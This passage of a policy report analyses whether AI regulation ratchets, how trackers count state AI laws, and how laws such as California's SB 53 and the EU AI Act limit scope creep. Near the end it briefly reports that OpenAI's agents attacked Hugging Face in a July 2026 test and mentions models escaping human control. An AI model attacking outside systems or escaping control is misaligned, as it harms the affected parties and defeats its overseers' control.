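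A voluntary agreement has led to compulsory rules before. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in July and September 2023. He signed Executive Order 14110 that October. Congress is now considering a bill with many of the accord's features, but the White House has so far preferred what Trump calls "self-policing".

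### A company drops its own rule

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

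Its models were becoming more dangerous at the time, so the change was not a response to reassuring evidence. Crawford's explanation of why companies escape excessive caution fits the change better, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. But competition can just as easily make a company less cautious than it should be. The six companies that signed the accord will face the same pressure, especially while rivals such as Microsoft remain outside it.

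### Ratchet, pendulum or response to events

Early 2025 fits the view of American AI policy as a pendulum that changes direction when a new party takes power. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day and abandoned the diffusion rule within four months. Neither decision followed any discovery that AI was safer than Biden had thought. John Graham found the same "ping ponging" in environmental rules after 2017.

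Changes of party in power can't explain the policy shifts in 2026 or in Colorado. In 2026, the same president who had loosened Biden's rules asked for early access to new models after Mythos showed how well AI could find security flaws, and he signed the accord after the summer's break-ins. In Colorado, the same governor signed both laws.

Events better explain what happened in 2026, but they haven't produced anything like a full ratchet. In late 2024, a company training one of the largest models had to give the federal government its test results. Two years later, it could legally refuse to take part in federal testing, although models had become far more capable. State laws such as SB 53 have filled part of the gap, but developers' federal legal duties became lighter as the danger grew, the opposite of what a ratchet would produce.

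Regulation that expands and then reverses isn't necessarily good for companies. A chip exporter could have spent four months preparing for the diffusion rule and then learned, two days before the deadline, that nobody would enforce it. Builders of nuclear reactors had a similar problem in the 1970s, when unstable rules probably cost them more than strict ones did.

### Whether this applies to statutes

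The harder a measure was to adopt, the harder it usually is to repeal.

| Measure | What reversal required | Time from adoption to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | The president's signature | Under 15 months |
| Diffusion rule | An announcement to stop enforcement, then a new rule to remove the text | 4 months to stop enforcement, 22 months to remove most of the text |
| Colorado's act | A vote in both chambers and the governor's signature | 2 years |

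A federal statute would be harder to repeal than any of these, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The end of Order 14110 is therefore poor evidence that Congress would repeal a bad AI law. Presidents also tend to use orders when they can't get a law through Congress, so their orders may start with less support.

Rules may persist because politicians fear blame for removing a safeguard, or because repeal takes too many votes. The easy reversals help separate these explanations. Trump needed no votes to revoke Biden's executive order, so of the two, only fear of blame could have stopped him, and it didn't. This suggests the fear is weak for a new president who has promised voters a change, but it doesn't show that Congress would have the votes to repeal a statute.

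Colorado's act is better evidence about statutes, but it had never taken effect. The diffusion rule and the EU's high-risk duties were also loosened shortly before companies had to comply. At that stage, few firms have paid for the staff and systems that might later give them a reason to defend a rule. An AI law that companies have followed for ten years may be much harder to repeal.

A statute can also matter by delegating power, as it does with chip controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive decide which technologies need an export licence. Under Biden and Trump, the Commerce Department used this power to write hundreds of pages of rules, and to drop some of them, without a new law from Congress. The power remains even after a president withdraws a particular rule.

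## Counting AI regulation

During the 2026 debate over overriding state AI laws, White House adviser David Sacks cited 1,200 AI bills that state legislators had introduced. Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that states had enacted only 136 AI bills in 2025, only 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. These figures don't show whether AI rules tighten once they are law. Researchers can also count binding words such as "shall" or analyse legal texts with software, but those methods can mislead too.

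### Bills

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 1,208 state AI bills introduced and 144 enacted in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked "over 1,200", according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*.

Counts of enacted laws vary more. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports 150 for 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives 159, a count from Brennen's centre at New York University (NYU). *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100 laws in 38 states. That count may date from the middle of the year, since the NYU centre found 39 states with new AI laws by 1 July and 46 by the end of December.

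The trackers also define AI laws differently. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes bills on driverless cars, facial recognition and money for AI education. Stanford counts a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The definition affects the trend as well as the total. MultiState's count of new laws grew by 45 percent from 2024 to 2025, while Stanford's grew by 15 percent if we take the 2024 figure from the previous edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

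The counts differ more for 2026. NCSL had counted over 800 bills by 20 March, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* includes a copy of MultiState's tracker from the same month, which listed 1,561. Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) counts 25 fewer laws for the first half of the year than the NYU centre does.

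| State AI bills | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, NCSL | – | Over 1,200 | Over 800 by 20 March |
| Introduced, MultiState | 635 | 1,208 | 1,561 by March |
| Enacted, MultiState | 99 | 144 | – |
| Enacted, Stanford HAI | 131 | 150 | – |
| Enacted, NYU | – | 159 (121 by 1 July) | 109 by 1 July |
| Passed or enacted, Transparency Coalition | – | – | 84 by 30 June |

Figures from 2026 can be cited to show that AI regulation was accelerating or slowing, depending on whether one counts bills or laws. MultiState's count of AI bills had exceeded the 2025 total by March, but by July states had enacted 10 percent fewer AI laws than a year earlier.

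### What inflates the totals

Most of the new laws ask nothing of AI companies. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 as follows:

- 67 concern deepfakes, and mostly target the people who make or share them
- 28 bind private companies that develop or use AI
- 27 impose no duties at all, such as laws that set up a study commission
- 22 bind only public bodies, such as police forces that use AI to write reports

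About 19 percent of the laws, and about 2 percent of the bills introduced, bind private developers or the businesses that use their systems. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which covers the first 136 laws of the year, lists 26 that impose duties on private parties and classifies only ten of those as applying to developers. One of the ten is an Oregon law that bars nonhumans from using certain nursing titles.

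Bills on government's own use of AI also make up much of the total. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* counted 223 of them, more than for any other theme.

Some bills appear more than once. In New York and several other states, a senator and an Assembly member often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills when introduced but as one law if passed. In 21 states, unfinished bills from 2025 died at the end of the year, so their sponsors had to reintroduce them in 2026. If two New York legislators introduce twin chatbot bills in two successive sessions and the bills fail both times, a running total counts four bills for one proposal.

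Bills that mention AI only in passing also inflate the counts. CAID (2026), which tracks state AI legislation, found 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026, but AI was the main subject of only 38.

A law that loosens regulation still adds one to the count, which is a more serious problem for testing the ratchet claim. Montana's "right to compute" act of 2025 limits the state government's power to restrict owning and using computers, but it counts as an AI law in these totals. After Colorado replaced its AI act with a narrower one in 2026, a tracker that only adds new laws would show two AI laws for the state instead of one.

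Federal counts have the same problem. Stanford recorded 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. Its list includes the diffusion rule on chip exports, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 while Trump was dismantling Biden's AI policy.

Bill counts are still useful for measuring how much attention legislators give to AI. They also partly capture a cost that a study of any single law would not show. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that the main problem for startups is inconsistency, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, makes the same complaint on behalf of larger technology companies. Complying with twelve mild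 laws that contradict one another could cost more than complying with one strict law. But this cost comes from having many legislatures, and it could grow even if none of them ever tightened a law.

### Binding words

A restriction count measures regulation by the number of restrictive terms in the text of rules, instead of the number of laws. Mercatus Center's *Mapping Regulatory Restrictions in US States* describes the best-known version, RegData, which counts five terms: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". RegData then uses machine learning to estimate how relevant each restriction is to each industry. Its state version covers the regulations of 46 states and the District of Columbia.

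RegData's count has two advantages over a bill count. It can fall when officials delete a rule, and anyone who runs the same software on the same text will get the same number. The study of COVID-19 rules that introduced yearly restriction counts for each state used a measure of this kind. The Mercatus Center itself calls the count a proxy for the obligations and prohibitions in a text.

Counting words such as "shall" and "may not" can be a loose proxy for the amount of regulation, as a 2025 California law, AB 316, shows. The law stops a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) quotes the law as providing that "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert" that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The quoted wording scores 2 because it contains both "shall" and "may not", although both halves forbid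 the same argument.

The table applies the method to some other rules. The first and third paraphrase real laws, and the rest are invented.

| Rule | Count | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer shall write, implement and publish a safety framework (SB 53) | 1 | Probably months of specialist work, then continuing compliance |
| The same duty in three sentences, each with its own "shall" | 3 | The same |
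| An entity that is not human may not use a nursing title (Oregon's HB 2748) | 1 | Renaming a product, if it has such a name |
| A developer is not required to publish trade secrets | 1 | None, because this is an exemption |
| The office may set stricter standards for audits | 0 | Possibly large, depending on the office |

SB 53's main duty and Oregon's rule on nursing titles have the same score, though the first requires a company to plan for catastrophes and the second can cost almost nothing to follow. The last two rows are a bigger problem for testing the ratchet, because an exemption raises the count, while delegated power adds nothing until the office uses it.

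The count also misses changes to the numbers in a law. If legislators lowered a law's revenue threshold from $500 million to $25 million, many more companies would have to comply, but the number of binding words would stay the same. A word count would have missed how ALARA tightened in practice, because the rule's wording hardly changed for decades.

State RegData would also miss California's SB 53, because SB 53 is a statute and the database covers administrative codes, where agencies put their regulations, according to the Mercatus Center's *Comparing Regulations across US States*. It would count any regulations written by New York's new AI office. The database could therefore show that New York regulates frontier developers and California doesn't, although the two states' laws are similar. Researchers could avoid this by running the software on statutes too. The Mercatus Center has already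 used the software to compare jurisdictions in Australia, Canada and the United States.

Nobody appears to have published a RegData count of an AI law yet. The nearest work may be *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine 2025), which uses existing research on the economic effects of regulation to argue that states should hold back on regulating AI. Such research can suggest what a typical restriction costs, but the table shows how much a particular restriction can differ from the typical one.

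### Software that reads laws

Text analysis tries to measure the content of laws. One technique, topic classification, sorts texts by subject. A common program groups words that tend to occur together, so "wages", "hiring" and "workers" might form one topic, and then estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ha that applied this program to 204 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2021 and 2024.

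Topic classification could help detect scope creep. If the share of a catastrophic-risk law devoted to employment rises from zero to 20 percent, someone has probably added another goal. But a classifier can't distinguish a clause that regulates hiring software from one that exempts it, because both use the same words.

In the largest project of this kind, the MIT AI Risk Initiative scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents, mostly to see which dangers they address. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that each document received a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors, and that a high score required specific references and several sentences of description. The scores have a similar limit because they measure how fully a document discusses a risk, so a long voluntary guide to cyberattacks could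 outscore a one-sentence ban on them. The archive behind the project also mixes enacted federal laws with proposed ones, so anyone using it to study a ratchet would have to separate them.

Other software compares drafts by counting the phrases they share, or by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The first method is good at finding copied text, such as the New York clauses that came from California. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* uses the second to score AI policies by how closely they match descriptions of particular goals, which the researchers wrote with the help of expert interviews.

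Text similarity doesn't measure whether a rule became stricter or looser, though. Changing "a developer shall publish its audit" to "a developer may publish its audit" alters one word in six but removes the duty. A long new preamble might make two texts look very different without changing anyone's obligations.

Comparing enacted laws can also miss influence that occurs before a state passes a law. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders on published political science, including a 2021 study of American smoking bans by Gilardi and colleagues. They concluded that bans in other states affect how public debate in a state defines the issue before that state adopts any ban itself. This is close to Volokh's point that a first law can change attitudes.

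### How accurate language models are

A language model can follow written instructions, so researchers can ask it whether an amendment tightens a law. They then have people classify a sample of amendments by hand and check how often the model agrees with them.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) gives some of the most detailed results, though it studies speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, not laws. Its model had to decide whether each speech was relevant, then identify which problems and remedies the speaker discussed. The researchers compared its answers with human coding of 728 speeches, in two groups:

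| | Main sample | Difficult sample |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 538 | 190 |
| Agreement on relevance | 97.8% | 85.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.947 | 0.679 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The main sample's figures imply that guessing would have produced about 58.5 percent agreement. The model's agreement was 39.3 points higher, out of a possible 41.5, which gives a kappa of 0.947. The researchers filled the difficult sample with borderline speeches, rare categories and cases on which coders had disagreed before.

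Legal texts may be more like the difficult sample, because a short phrase can decide what a rule means. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) collected 1.8 million sections of state law and tested five AI models on questions about labour statutes. Google's Gemini misread a legal threshold when it compared Colorado's statute with its federal template. The study still concluded that AI could help people with this work. For now, a model should probably find the relevant clauses and a person should decide what they do.

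Even a highly accurate model may miscount loosening if loosening is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 amendments loosen a law, and a model correctly classifies 95 percent of the amendments that loosen a law and 95 percent of those that don't. It will find about 48 of the 50, but it will also wrongly mark about 48 of the other 950, so about half of the amendments it marks as loosening will be errors. A model that often overlooked loosening would instead produce evidence of a ratchet where none existed. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy for tightening and loosening separately.

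### What a test of the ratchet needs

The ratchet claim is about what happens to rules after adoption, so researchers have to follow the same laws over time. They might begin with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois audit law and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Each year, they would record every change in stringency and scope, including changes in guidance and enforcement.

Anyone counting AI regulation would need to separate enacted text from proposals, because counting every bill would make failed proposals look like growth in regulation. Software can help make this distinction. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes an AI agent that searches summaries of over 80,000 bills in Congress and checks which ones became law.

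Coders also have to look for decreases in regulation as carefully as for increases, because decreases often leave less evidence. A new duty usually comes with a new law and a press release, while a decrease may be a postponed start date, a higher threshold or an official's decision to stop enforcing a rule. The diffusion rule, for example, stayed on the books for eighteen months after officials stopped enforcing it.

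The results could go into an asymmetry score. This score is this report's own suggestion, not an established measure:

asymmetry = (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases)

The score runs from −1, if every change loosened the rules, to 1, if every change tightened them. With 12 tightening amendments and 4 loosening ones, it is 8/16, or 0.5. If each amendment were equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, 12 or more of the 16 would tighten them only about 4 percent of the time. Three tightening amendments and one loosening one also score 0.5, but under the same assumption, at least three of four would tighten the rules 31 percent of the time. The number of amendments should therefore always appear beside the score, along with the number of laws that nobody amended.

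The score treats every change equally, so a longer form would count as much as a ban. It also depends on the coding rules. Biden's Order 14110 and the diffusion rule would count as tightening. Trump's revocation of the order, the end of the diffusion rule's enforcement and easier chip licences for China would count as loosening. Those five measures score −0.2. If the voluntary testing order and the White House accord of 2026 also count as tightening, the score rises to 0.14. Seven hand-picked measures are not evidence of a trend, but they show that one decision about voluntary rules can change the score's sign. Researchers should write down such decisions before coding.

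Extensions of expiry dates are also hard to code. In 2025 Utah postponed the expiry of its AI disclosure law to July 2027. The duties stayed the same, so a coder might record no change, but without the extension companies would have been free of them sooner. Extensions are therefore relevant to whether reversal is rare, and recording them separately is better than leaving them out.

A high score still wouldn't show that the growth was unjustified. Suppose 9 of the 12 tightening amendments followed new evidence of danger, and 1 of the 4 loosening amendments followed reassuring evidence. That leaves three of each that followed no new evidence, so the score for those six amendments alone is zero. The rules would have become much stricter overall, but only in response to new evidence. Even tightening without new evidence might be right if the original law was too weak.

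A low score can mislead in the other direction. If a danger has almost disappeared but officials loosen the rules only as often as they tighten them, the score is zero even though the rules stay strict after most of the reason for them has gone.

Each amendment needs a second label for whether the evidence of danger had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Coders will often disagree about that label. For the Illinois audits, one coder might point to developers' own warnings about biological weapons, while another might reply that an audit of paperwork does little about bioweapons. It would be better to publish both coders' labels, and the score under each, than to force them to agree.

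## Drafting AI laws that keep to their purpose

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, includes several clauses that limit how far officials can extend it. Good drafting can't stop a later legislature from rewriting a law, but it can ensure that rules change by public vote rather than by an official's decision, and that loosening them is no harder than tightening them.

### Defining the harm

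A closed definition, which lists the harms a law covers and has no catch-all, guards against scope creep. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk much as the later Illinois law does. The definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, and only if they happen in one of a few listed ways. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. SB 53 has no clause that officials could use against AI tutors or biased hiring software.

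A closed definition can still widen if its numerical thresholds fall. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final threshold is lower, so the definition covers smaller disasters. Inflation will widen it further, because SB 53 doesn't adjust its dollar figures, as SB 1047 would have done every year. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now. SB 53 also requires judges to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, which gives them some room in borderline cases.

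### Thresholds and who can change them

Thresholds limit which developers a law covers. If a threshold is based on computing power, a company can know before training whether the law will apply, because developers allocate computing power well in advance, as Pinsent Masons reports from the EU AI Act's recitals. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, so somebody has to update the threshold, and whoever updates it may be able to widen the law.

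The July 2024 draft of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, SB 1047, covered new models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of cost. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have changed both compute thresholds. If a company spent $200,000 fine-tuning a large model for law firms, the Division could have brought that model under the law by setting the fine-tuning threshold low enough, as Ball feared.

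In August Senator Wiener gave this power to the Government Operations Agency but added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning. Calvin, writing for a group that supported the bill, stressed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change this minimum. The blogger Zvi explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill covered a model only if it met both the compute test and the cost test. The law firms' model would therefore have stayed outside the bill whatever the agency did. The $100 million figure would also have risen with inflation, according to Inside Global Tech.

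Only the legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records that legislators removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers and replaced it with a yearly report. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

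The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented these reports as a way to keep the law up to date with new technology. The department can use them to recommend wider or narrower coverage, but it doesn't have to ask whether the duties are still worth their cost, and the legislature can ignore the reports.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more freedom. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will exceed it.

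| Law or draft | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | Minimum cost of $100 million, for new models only |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | The same | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Minimum cost of $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature | Needs a new statute |
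| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission | Parliament or the Council can object |

Under *Article 97*, Parliament and the Council have three months to block a change, and either can extend the period by another three. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. By contrast, the Commission's new power to limit duties that product laws already cover can only loosen the Act.

### Regulating companies instead of models

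Dean Ball, who wrote the story about the Frontier Model Division, later proposed a different kind of threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses.

They thought compute thresholds were already failing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini beat many of the largest models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power for it to fall under SB 1047.

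Computing power is also hard to count. Suppose a training run fails after 0.4 × 10^26 operations, and the developer starts again and uses 0.8 × 10^26. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in the total but doesn't mention failed attempts, so the model could be above or below the threshold, depending on whether the failed run counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that two states with the same threshold might answer such questions differently.

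Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Large companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to revise the figure less often. The clause also excludes startups, schools and law firms, however capable the models they use become.

A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that courts and bank regulators have long dealt with such tricks. SB 53 already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Deciding which research counts is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition depends partly on whether a model is meant to match "typical human cognition", a phrase that lawyers could argue about for years.

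It also matters whether a law sets its threshold by spending or by revenue. A startup that spends $2 billion of investors' money on research but earns $50 million would fall under the sample clause. Under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties of a smaller developer, because the heaviest ones apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. That threshold covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

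Regulating companies reduces the number of developers covered, but it can let officials examine more of what each one does. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to be able to cover a developer's staff vetting, internal governance and protection of secret algorithms. They said their approach was compatible with anything from simple disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants face. Their approach therefore limits how far a law spreads to new companies but does not stop the rules from becoming stricter for those already covered.

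### Limits on agencies and other governments

SB 53 gives officials little power to write rules. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if that standard is at least roughly as strict, but the office has no general power to add duties. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties.

These limits stop an agency from tightening the law by regulation, but enforcement can still change what the law means in practice. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, so a cautious developer may promise less in it.

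Preemption stops other governments from adding rules of their own. SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since January 2025 on frontier developers' "management of catastrophic risk". San Francisco, for example, can't require a second safety plan, although it could still regulate other harms from AI.

Federal preemption of state law is a much bigger step. When Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Salib (2025) objected in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that the ban would solve a problem that didn't exist, since no state had yet passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. He also expected no federal safety law to replace the state laws that the ban would block. If states later passed conflicting laws, he argued, Congress could override them then.

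Salib also predicted that states might copy a good law instead of writing incompatible ones. He was partly right. New York took much of its final text from California, but Illinois added audits. A federal law that set maximum as well as minimum requirements would have stopped Illinois from doing so. It would also have left states with no fallback if federal officials neglected the problem.

### A stopping point for reasonable care

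ALARA became stricter in practice partly because nobody could tell when a nuclear plant had done enough. AI laws could repeat this mistake. The July draft of SB 1047 listed specific protections and then required "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks. The August amendments replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care", which Calvin described as the most common standard in existing liability law. Reasonable care means doing what a reasonable person would have done in the developer's place.

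Salib defended flexible standards because nobody yet knows the best precautions against AI disasters. Under a flexible standard, a developer can choose among thousands of possible safeguards, whereas a detailed rule might require the wrong one. This is a good reason not to list every safeguard in a statute, but the developer still doesn't know when it can stop adding safeguards.

A flexible standard can also become stricter on its own if courts compare companies with each other. One draft of SB 1047 would have had jurors consider whether a developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of comparable developers. If every company tries to stay slightly above the average, the average will rise each year even when the danger hasn't increased.

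A cost-benefit test can provide a stopping point. Presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981. But agencies usually do this before issuing a rule, so it doesn't tell a company how much the rule requires of it later. The price that nuclear regulators put on a person-rem did this for reactor releases, though the law set no such price for workers' doses. A clause for AI would need to apply to the whole duty, and might read:

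> (1) A large frontier developer shall take reasonable care to reduce catastrophic risk from its frontier models.
>
> (2) This duty does not require a measure whose yearly cost exceeds twice the yearly harm that an independent evaluator expects it to prevent. Each death or serious injury counts as $10 million, adjusted yearly for inflation, and property damage counts at its value.
>
> (3) The developer shall obtain a new estimate every year and whenever it learns of evidence that could change the result.
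>
> (4) The developer's profits are not a reason to require a further measure.
>
> (5) The developer may withdraw a measure that no longer passes the test in paragraph (2).

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an incident that would kill 1,000 people and do $1 billion of damage. Under the clause, that harm counts as $11 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk prevents an expected $5.5 million of harm a year, so the developer must adopt it if it costs less than $11 million. A safeguard costing $8 million would therefore be required.

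A second safeguard, also costing $8 million, would halve the remaining risk. It would prevent only $2.75 million of expected harm, so the developer could refuse to pay more than $5.5 million for it. If new tests showed that the remaining risk was ten times higher, the limit would rise to $55 million and the developer would have to buy the second safeguard. If the original risk turned out to be a tenth of the first estimate, the developer could drop even the first safeguard.

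The clause's weak point is the probability estimate. Nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance with confidence, and a developer will prefer an evaluator who gives low numbers. Doubling the expected benefit allows for some underestimation but not a tenfold error. The clause would probably work best for dangers that researchers can test repeatedly, such as help with cyberattacks, and worst for a model escaping human control. Even so, evaluators would be arguing about a stated number, which others can check, instead of the word "reasonable".

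### Reviews and sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, people who want to keep a restriction have to win a vote to renew it. SB 53's duties on developers have no expiry date. Its closest equivalent to a sunset clause is a provision that dissolves the group planning CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, once the group delivers its report.

The EU AI Act has a much weaker form of sunset. The Commission's power to change thresholds lasts for five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*. They can also revoke it, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*. The Commission must report on its use of the power before each period ends, so there will at least be an occasion to debate it.

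Colorado passed the first general sunset law for American state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its law, under which most agencies expire after about twelve years unless legislators renew them. Since the late 1970s, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or moved about 50 more. Most agencies survive, but often with changed duties.

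A deadline also gives legislators something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held up a bill needed to keep the state medical board operating, because he wanted a special session on unrelated subjects, including property taxes and transgender people's use of toilets. The governor called the session. If an AI law needed renewal every few years, legislators could use the deadlines to press unrelated causes in the same way.

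The best-known warning about sunset clauses comes from surveillance law. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 of its provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records. In 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the government was collecting telephone records in bulk, Congress used a deadline to end that programme. The two powers lapsed in 2020.

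Congress also renewed Section 702, a separate power to monitor foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that must assist the government. A sunset clause can therefore give legislators an opportunity to expand a law.

But intelligence agencies lobby for their own powers, and the people they watch seldom know enough to organise. The balance of lobbying would be different for a sunset on an industry's duties. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 because gun owners and manufacturers had enough influence to block its renewal. Large AI companies could probably block renewals too. Sunsets may therefore be most likely to remove rules that powerful companies dislike, whether or not those rules are useful.

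Short deadlines also make it hard for developers to plan, because they don't know whether their duties will exist in two years. Unstable rules were especially expensive for nuclear builders. A five-year cycle, like the one for drug companies' fees, is a reasonable compromise.

### Which safeguards work in both directions

The table shows how each safeguard works if legislators don't vote again. A safeguard that prevents both tightening and loosening may preserve a bad rule.

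| Safeguard | What it blocks | Can rules tighten or widen without a vote? | Can they loosen or narrow without a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed definition of harm | Scope creep | No, apart from inflation | No |
| Fixed minimum costs, as in SB 1047 | Coverage of cheap models | Only above the minimum | Yes, if the agency raises the compute threshold |
| Yearly recommendations | Neglect of old thresholds | No | No |
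| The Commission's power over thresholds | Outdated thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue or spending threshold | Spread to small firms | Yes, as companies grow | Yes, if companies shrink |
| Limits on rulemaking | New duties written by officials | Only through enforcement | Only through enforcement |
| Local preemption | Extra city rules | No | No |
| Stopping point for reasonable care | Stricter duties without greater danger | Yes, if estimated risk rises | Yes, if it falls |
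| Sunset clause | Survival through neglect | No | Yes, when the law expires |

Only the stopping point responds in both directions to evidence of danger without giving officials a say over the threshold. The Commission's power is just as flexible, but it depends on officials whose incentives may favour caution. Legislators could correct for this by requiring an agency to publish annual cases for both raising and lowering a threshold.

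### When a narrow law misses a new danger

A law that is hard to widen may fail at its own purpose. SB 53 limits several kinds of reportable incident to those that do harm. For example, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 appears to fall outside this duty because it injured nobody and began in a test, even though officials would want to hear about that kind of warning.

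Dangerous abilities may also spread to cheaper models. SB 53 says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that their approach would be inadequate on its own in that case, and that they had no very good answer for models behind the frontier. An accelerationist could read SB 53's sentence as announcing the next turn of the ratchet, but it also openly acknowledges what the law leaves out.

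In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare for such dangers without restricting AI early, by hiring experts, collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and sharing warnings with allies. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable may not have it in time. They reject the precautionary principle, partly because it offers little guidance on what to regulate. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of their own measures, which they claim would place only "negligible burdens" on companies.

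This is a strong argument for much of SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose information. It is weaker for two of the essay's other proposals. Winter and Bullock want governments to build capacity for voluntary testing and for mandatory testing before release, and a mandatory test could delay a product by weeks. They also want definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute, which would bring back the delegated power that California removed.

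Building this expertise early would also make later restrictions cheaper, as with Volokh's street cameras. But the same experts can find that a danger is smaller than people feared, as specialists did with recombinant DNA.

Legislators could let an agency respond quickly to a new danger by widening a definition or lowering a threshold for 180 days, after which the change would lapse unless legislators voted to keep it. The agency could lighten duties in the same way. Legislators might renew too many of the restrictions, as Congress did with surveillance powers, but they would have to do so in public, and companies would know when each one would otherwise end.
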